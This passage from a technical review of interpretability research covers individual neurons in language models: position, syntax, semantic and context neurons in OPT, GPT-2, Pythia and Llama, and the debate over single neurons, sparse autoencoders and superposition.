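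The formula also assumes that a neuron is either on or off. That is true of OPT's ReLU neurons but not of GPT-2's, because GELU also gives small negative values. Gurnee and colleagues followed the same procedure without describing how they adapted it. They could simply count any activation above zero as "on", as they do when measuring firing frequency. GELU never changes the sign of its input, so this threshold would be equivalent to ReLU's. However, it would ignore how strongly a neuron fires, so a neuron whose activation climbed steadily from 1 to 3 over every text would always be on and would score zero. Dividing the activations into several levels would detect such a neuron, but the scores would no longer be comparable with those from OPT.

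Both versions of the test rely only on observing ordinary text. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* tests the latents of a sparse autoencoder more directly, by holding the token fixed while changing its position, and then the reverse. The same could be done for neurons in layer 0, where context has had little chance to mix in.

### Position neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues sorted OPT's position neurons by how their firing changes along the text. Oscillating neurons switch on and off repeatedly. Others fire only before or only after a certain point. A third group is reliably on, or reliably off, in one stretch of the text, and elsewhere its firing depends on the content. The rest vary with position but are never fully predictable from it.

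The clearest case is in the second layer of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Ten strongly oscillating neurons there have nearly the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount. Together they cover all the positions, and none is redundant, whereas GPT-2's unigram neurons include near-duplicates.

Shifted patterns are an efficient way to represent position. For example, one neuron might be on for 100 tokens and off for the next 100, repeatedly, while a second follows the same pattern 50 tokens later. Their four combinations of on and off divide each 200-token cycle into quarters. These combinations repeat every cycle, but a neuron that switches off permanently at position 200 would distinguish the first cycle from the rest. Voita and colleagues conclude that small OPT models can determine absolute position fairly accurately by combining both kinds of neuron.

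Oscillating neurons are the most common kind of position neuron in the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that switch once also disappear, and the less exact third group becomes more common. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. That may be right, but the test examines one neuron at a time, so it could miss a large model that represents position just as accurately across many neurons. Training a classifier to read the position from a whole layer would help decide between these explanations.

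Training length matters as well as model size. When Voita and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter model themselves, it had strong position neurons after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches, but oscillating ones only after 300,000.

A version trained without position encoding still had many strong position neurons after 300,000 batches, but none of them oscillated. Such a model can compute rough position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a tenth of it at position 10 and a five-hundredth at position 500. A neuron that responds to this amount could easily separate early positions from late ones, but it would be much less able to distinguish position 500 from 501, which may be why the model had no finer patterns.

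Position neurons fit poorly with an influential theory that the MLP acts as a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the text and raises the scores of tokens likely to follow. Token detectors fit the theory reasonably well. Strong position neurons, however, respond to no textual pattern, and Voita and colleagues found that their output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens.

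### Models with rotary position encoding

Many later language models use rotary position encoding instead of position embeddings. It rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. These models add no position information to the residual stream at the start, so a neuron in layer 0 receives no position vector. Pythia-160M uses rotary encoding for a quarter of the dimensions in each head. Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia-160M for universal neurons, but the position neurons they show are from GPT-2.

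Absolute position still affects these models, at least in attention. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced it to two sources in three rotary architectures. The first is the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and this rule means that the number of tokens sharing them grows along the text. The second is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector therefore develops the same way whatever follows, and later heads can use it as a reference point. Replacing the embedding of the beginning-of-text marker removed 40% of this second effect at early positions.

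*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports quite different results for encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole text in both directions. Probes trained to recover a token's position from a rotary model's internal vectors explained at most 32% of the variation in any layer, against 99% in the early layers of a model with absolute position encoding. Encoders lack the restriction that Ruscio and colleagues identified as a source of absolute position, so a rotary model of the GPT type might well retain more information about position.

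Rotary encoding may also change how many layers of a model use position vectors. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) compared the damage from removing position vectors from a model's activations with the damage from removing random vectors of the same length. With absolute encoding alone, removing the position vectors consistently did more damage, but in a model with both absolute and rotary encoding, the difference disappeared after layer 2.

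None of these studies looked for individual position neurons. If rotary models of the GPT type have them, the best guide is probably the OPT model without position encoding, since it also had to derive absolute position from attention. On that basis, the neurons would separate early positions from late ones, and few or none would oscillate.

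## Syntax and semantic neurons

Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as plurals, and semantic neurons respond to what the text is about. Both differ from position neurons, which hardly respond to a text's content.

### Neurons for grammar

Gurnee and colleagues looked for syntax neurons using three kinds of label that the language parser spaCy assigned to their text. In "The dogs were barking", for example, spaCy marks "dogs" as a noun (its part of speech), as the subject of "barking" (its grammatical role) and as plural (its word form). Many universal neurons in GPT-2 fired selectively for basic features of this kind, including negation, plurals and particular verb forms.

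These neurons aren't concentrated in any part of the network. One plausible reason is that some grammatical features need more context than others. The token " not" nearly always signals negation, so a neuron in an early layer could detect negation from the token alone, and that neuron would be hard to distinguish from a unigram neuron. But " put" can be present tense, past tense or a participle, and only the earlier words can show which it is. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

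Some of spaCy's labels also depend on words that come later in the sentence, which the parser can read but GPT-2 can't. For example, "released" is the main verb in "The prisoner released a statement" but a participle describing the prisoner in "The prisoner released yesterday was innocent". The text up to and including "released" is the same in both sentences, so every GPT-2 neuron has the same activation at that word. Even the best possible participle neuron will therefore make mistakes, which will lower its variance reduction score.

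Neurons can also follow categories that no grammar book uses. In the 2023 study of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues examined two verb neurons in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. They had found both with probes, which they scored by precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of labelled tokens that the neuron picks out, $FP$ the number of unlabelled tokens it picks out, and $FN$ the number of labelled tokens it misses. If a neuron picks out all 100 passive verbs in a text and 60 other tokens, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.63. Low precision suggests that the neuron's category is wider than the label, and low recall suggests that it is narrower. The variance reduction score used for GPT-2 can't distinguish between these two cases.

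A probe for passive verbs, such as "written" in "was written by", identified neuron L8.N8915 (number 8915 in layer 8). The neuron had high recall because it fired on all the passive verbs, but low precision because it also fired on neighbouring prepositions such as "by" and on participles that describe a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". Low precision can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, but these triggers are so closely related to passive verbs that a wider category is the better explanation.

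L9.N7566 came from a probe for verbs in general and had the opposite profile. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives such as "to write", but not on passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives ("a broken window"), plural main verbs ("they write") or participles in certain grammatical roles. Calling it a verb neuron would be roughly right, but anyone who used it to find verbs would miss these cases. GPT-2's syntax neurons may have similar exceptions, and matching neurons across seeds wouldn't reveal those exceptions if the matched neurons shared them.

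Examining a neuron's effect on the output can also correct its label. Some Pythia neurons always fire on punctuation that ends a sentence. They raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. But the lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so these neurons also seem to help the model write web addresses.

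### Neurons for topics and places

Gurnee and colleagues found many semantic neurons in GPT-2. One fires only in medical text, such as abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed. Three others fire most strongly on tokens for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America respectively. Many fire whenever the text isn't in English.

Topics are much harder to label than tokens or grammar. A program can easily check whether a token contains a digit, but not whether a sentence is about medicine. Gurnee and colleagues used two stand-ins for topic labels. One was the source of each text, since the Pile combines many separate collections. The other was a topic model based on singular value decomposition, which can start from a table of which words occur in which documents and find groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers then named the topics by hand.

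Both substitutes are crude. A source label covers every token in a document, including "the", and it mixes subject with style. A neuron that scores well on "PubMed abstract" might respond to medicine, to academic abstracts in general or to the vocabulary of clinical trials. Testing it on physics abstracts and on health advice for patients would help distinguish these possibilities. The topic model can only supply labels for the topics it finds, so a neuron that responds to knitting gets no label if the model finds no knitting topic.

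Gurnee and colleagues call this a best attempt and acknowledge that it left many interpretable neurons undiscovered and uncategorised. This also affects comparisons of the families' sizes, since unigram neurons were the most common kind they found but are also the easiest to test for.

A neuron can score well on a probing dataset and still be mislabeled. In the 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia for the names of athletes in particular sports and found neurons that seemed to detect them. They then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, and the hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada in general. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on the probing dataset, but in a wider sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activations and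 section headings for the rest.

### A neuron for French

The closest forerunners of GPT-2's semantic neurons are the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia, mostly in the middle layers. Context neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language. To find one for French, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament and trained a probe to predict the language. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average, so they recorded the activation on every token and confirmed that the neuron they had found fired on French text generally.

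Similar neurons respond to United States patents and to code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron, in layer 6 of the model with 1 billion parameters, fires on it only in Go code. This suggests a purpose for such neurons, since later layers could use the Go neuron's output to work out which language's rules apply.

Gurnee and colleagues then ablated context neurons one at a time. The model's loss (its prediction error) rose on the relevant kind of text and hardly changed elsewhere. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

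The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the loss starts at 3, an 8% increase adds 0.24, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 21%. A 0.2% increase lowers it by about 0.6%.

The smaller model has about 12,000 neurons and the larger one about 524,000, so a single neuron unsurprisingly matters less in the larger one. The larger model may have several neurons for French, or other ways to recognise it. As with the previous-token neurons, a small effect doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant.

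These neurons look monosemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues stress that this would be hard to prove. Someone would first have to define French. The French neuron also fires on French names in other contexts, and many of the code neurons stay off in comments, the notes programmers write inside their code. Comparing the neurons with labels chosen in advance can't show whether these are mistakes or whether the real feature is something like "associated with France" or "code that a computer will run".

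Even with a perfect definition, the researchers would have to check billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Suppose the neuron also fires on an unrelated phrase that appears once in every 10 million tokens. A random sample of a million tokens would have only about a 10% chance of including the phrase, and one occurrence would hardly change any average. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking by hand at the neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text unlikely to contain French.

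### Are single neurons the right unit?

For several years, many researchers thought that neurons were the wrong parts of a model to study. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. Its example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In their 2024 preprint on GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues also took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The journal version dropped this sentence, which went further than the results supported. The search shows that few neurons have a close counterpart in other models. A neuron without one could still have a single clear meaning in its own model, for example if other models split its function across several narrower neurons.

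The main alternative to neurons is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network in which Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption. From a vector $\mathbf{x}$ inside the model, it computes the latent activations $\mathbf{f}$, and from those a copy of the vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{f} = g\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

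The matrices $W$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are learned, and $g$ is typically ReLU. Training brings the copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping most latents at zero. Unlike neurons, an autoencoder needs extra training, and its copy is never exact, so part of what the model does remains unexplained.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can do the job about as well. They studied subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that accounts for this behaviour:

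1. They ran the model on pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed.
2. They multiplied each change by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the gap between the scores of "are" and "is".
3. They kept the neurons with the highest results and fixed all the others at their average activation.
4. They measured how much of the gap remained on new sentences.

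Their measure for the last step is faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms. It is measured in the full model, with every neuron outside the circuit held fixed, and with all neurons held fixed. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit working normally and 0 with all neurons fixed, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also held the circuit's neurons fixed and left the others alone, which should remove the gap.

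About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

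The task is narrow, though. The sentences follow four simple templates, and fixing a neuron at its average over such sentences preserves whatever they have in common. A neuron that signals that a verb comes next would still do so. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural, so the result doesn't mean that 100 neurons handle English grammar. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2's plural neurons play the same role.

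Arora and colleagues also asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including some for places in Texas. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. This goes further than the evidence for GPT-2's place neurons because it shows what the model uses the neurons for. But they chose the 23 by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

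### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata makes a much broader claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The distinction between poles hardly matters in GPT-2, where GELU never goes below about −0.17, but neurons in many newer models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

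The estimate also depends on how many weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It is a matter of judgment whether that is one job or several, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much cleaner neurons have become.

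Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

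A model can have clear neurons and still be very hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Cammarata's 90% figure is about what each neuron does, so these results don't contradict it, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that claim.

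Shone and Dunlap support the case for neurons with evidence about what neurons output. They report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this if a neuron's effect is clearer than the set of inputs that trigger it.

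### The case from superposition

Superposition remains a serious objection to describing neurons individually. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. If so, a list of what each neuron does would leave out much of what the model represents. For example, describing Pythia's three "social security" neurons one by one would miss the phrase they identify together.

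Turner and colleagues also point out that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Likewise, GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons all add to a vector of 1,024 numbers. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03, so one neuron's output will slightly affect many unrelated later neurons. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, someone reading the weights would find connections that serve no purpose.

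In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts this kind of compression in the residual stream but doubts that it also happens in the neurons, partly because having it in both places would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs it much more. The argument is reasonable for well-trained models, but it is hard to reconcile with the measurements from Pythia's early layers.

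Needing several neurons for a feature does not prove superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe restricted to a single neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, as with "social security", even though each neuron has a clear meaning.

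The best unit of analysis may depend on the layer and the feature, because Pythia uses shared neurons for word pairs in early layers but appears to have dedicated neurons for contexts in middle layers. It makes sense to start with single neurons, which require no additional training, as long as researchers also check whether a group of neurons represents information that none of them represents alone.

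A neuron's rare second meaning barely changes the average loss on ordinary text, but it could matter a great deal on the unusual input that triggers it. Such exceptions could therefore be important for explaining problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), this was one of the original reasons for studying models' internals.
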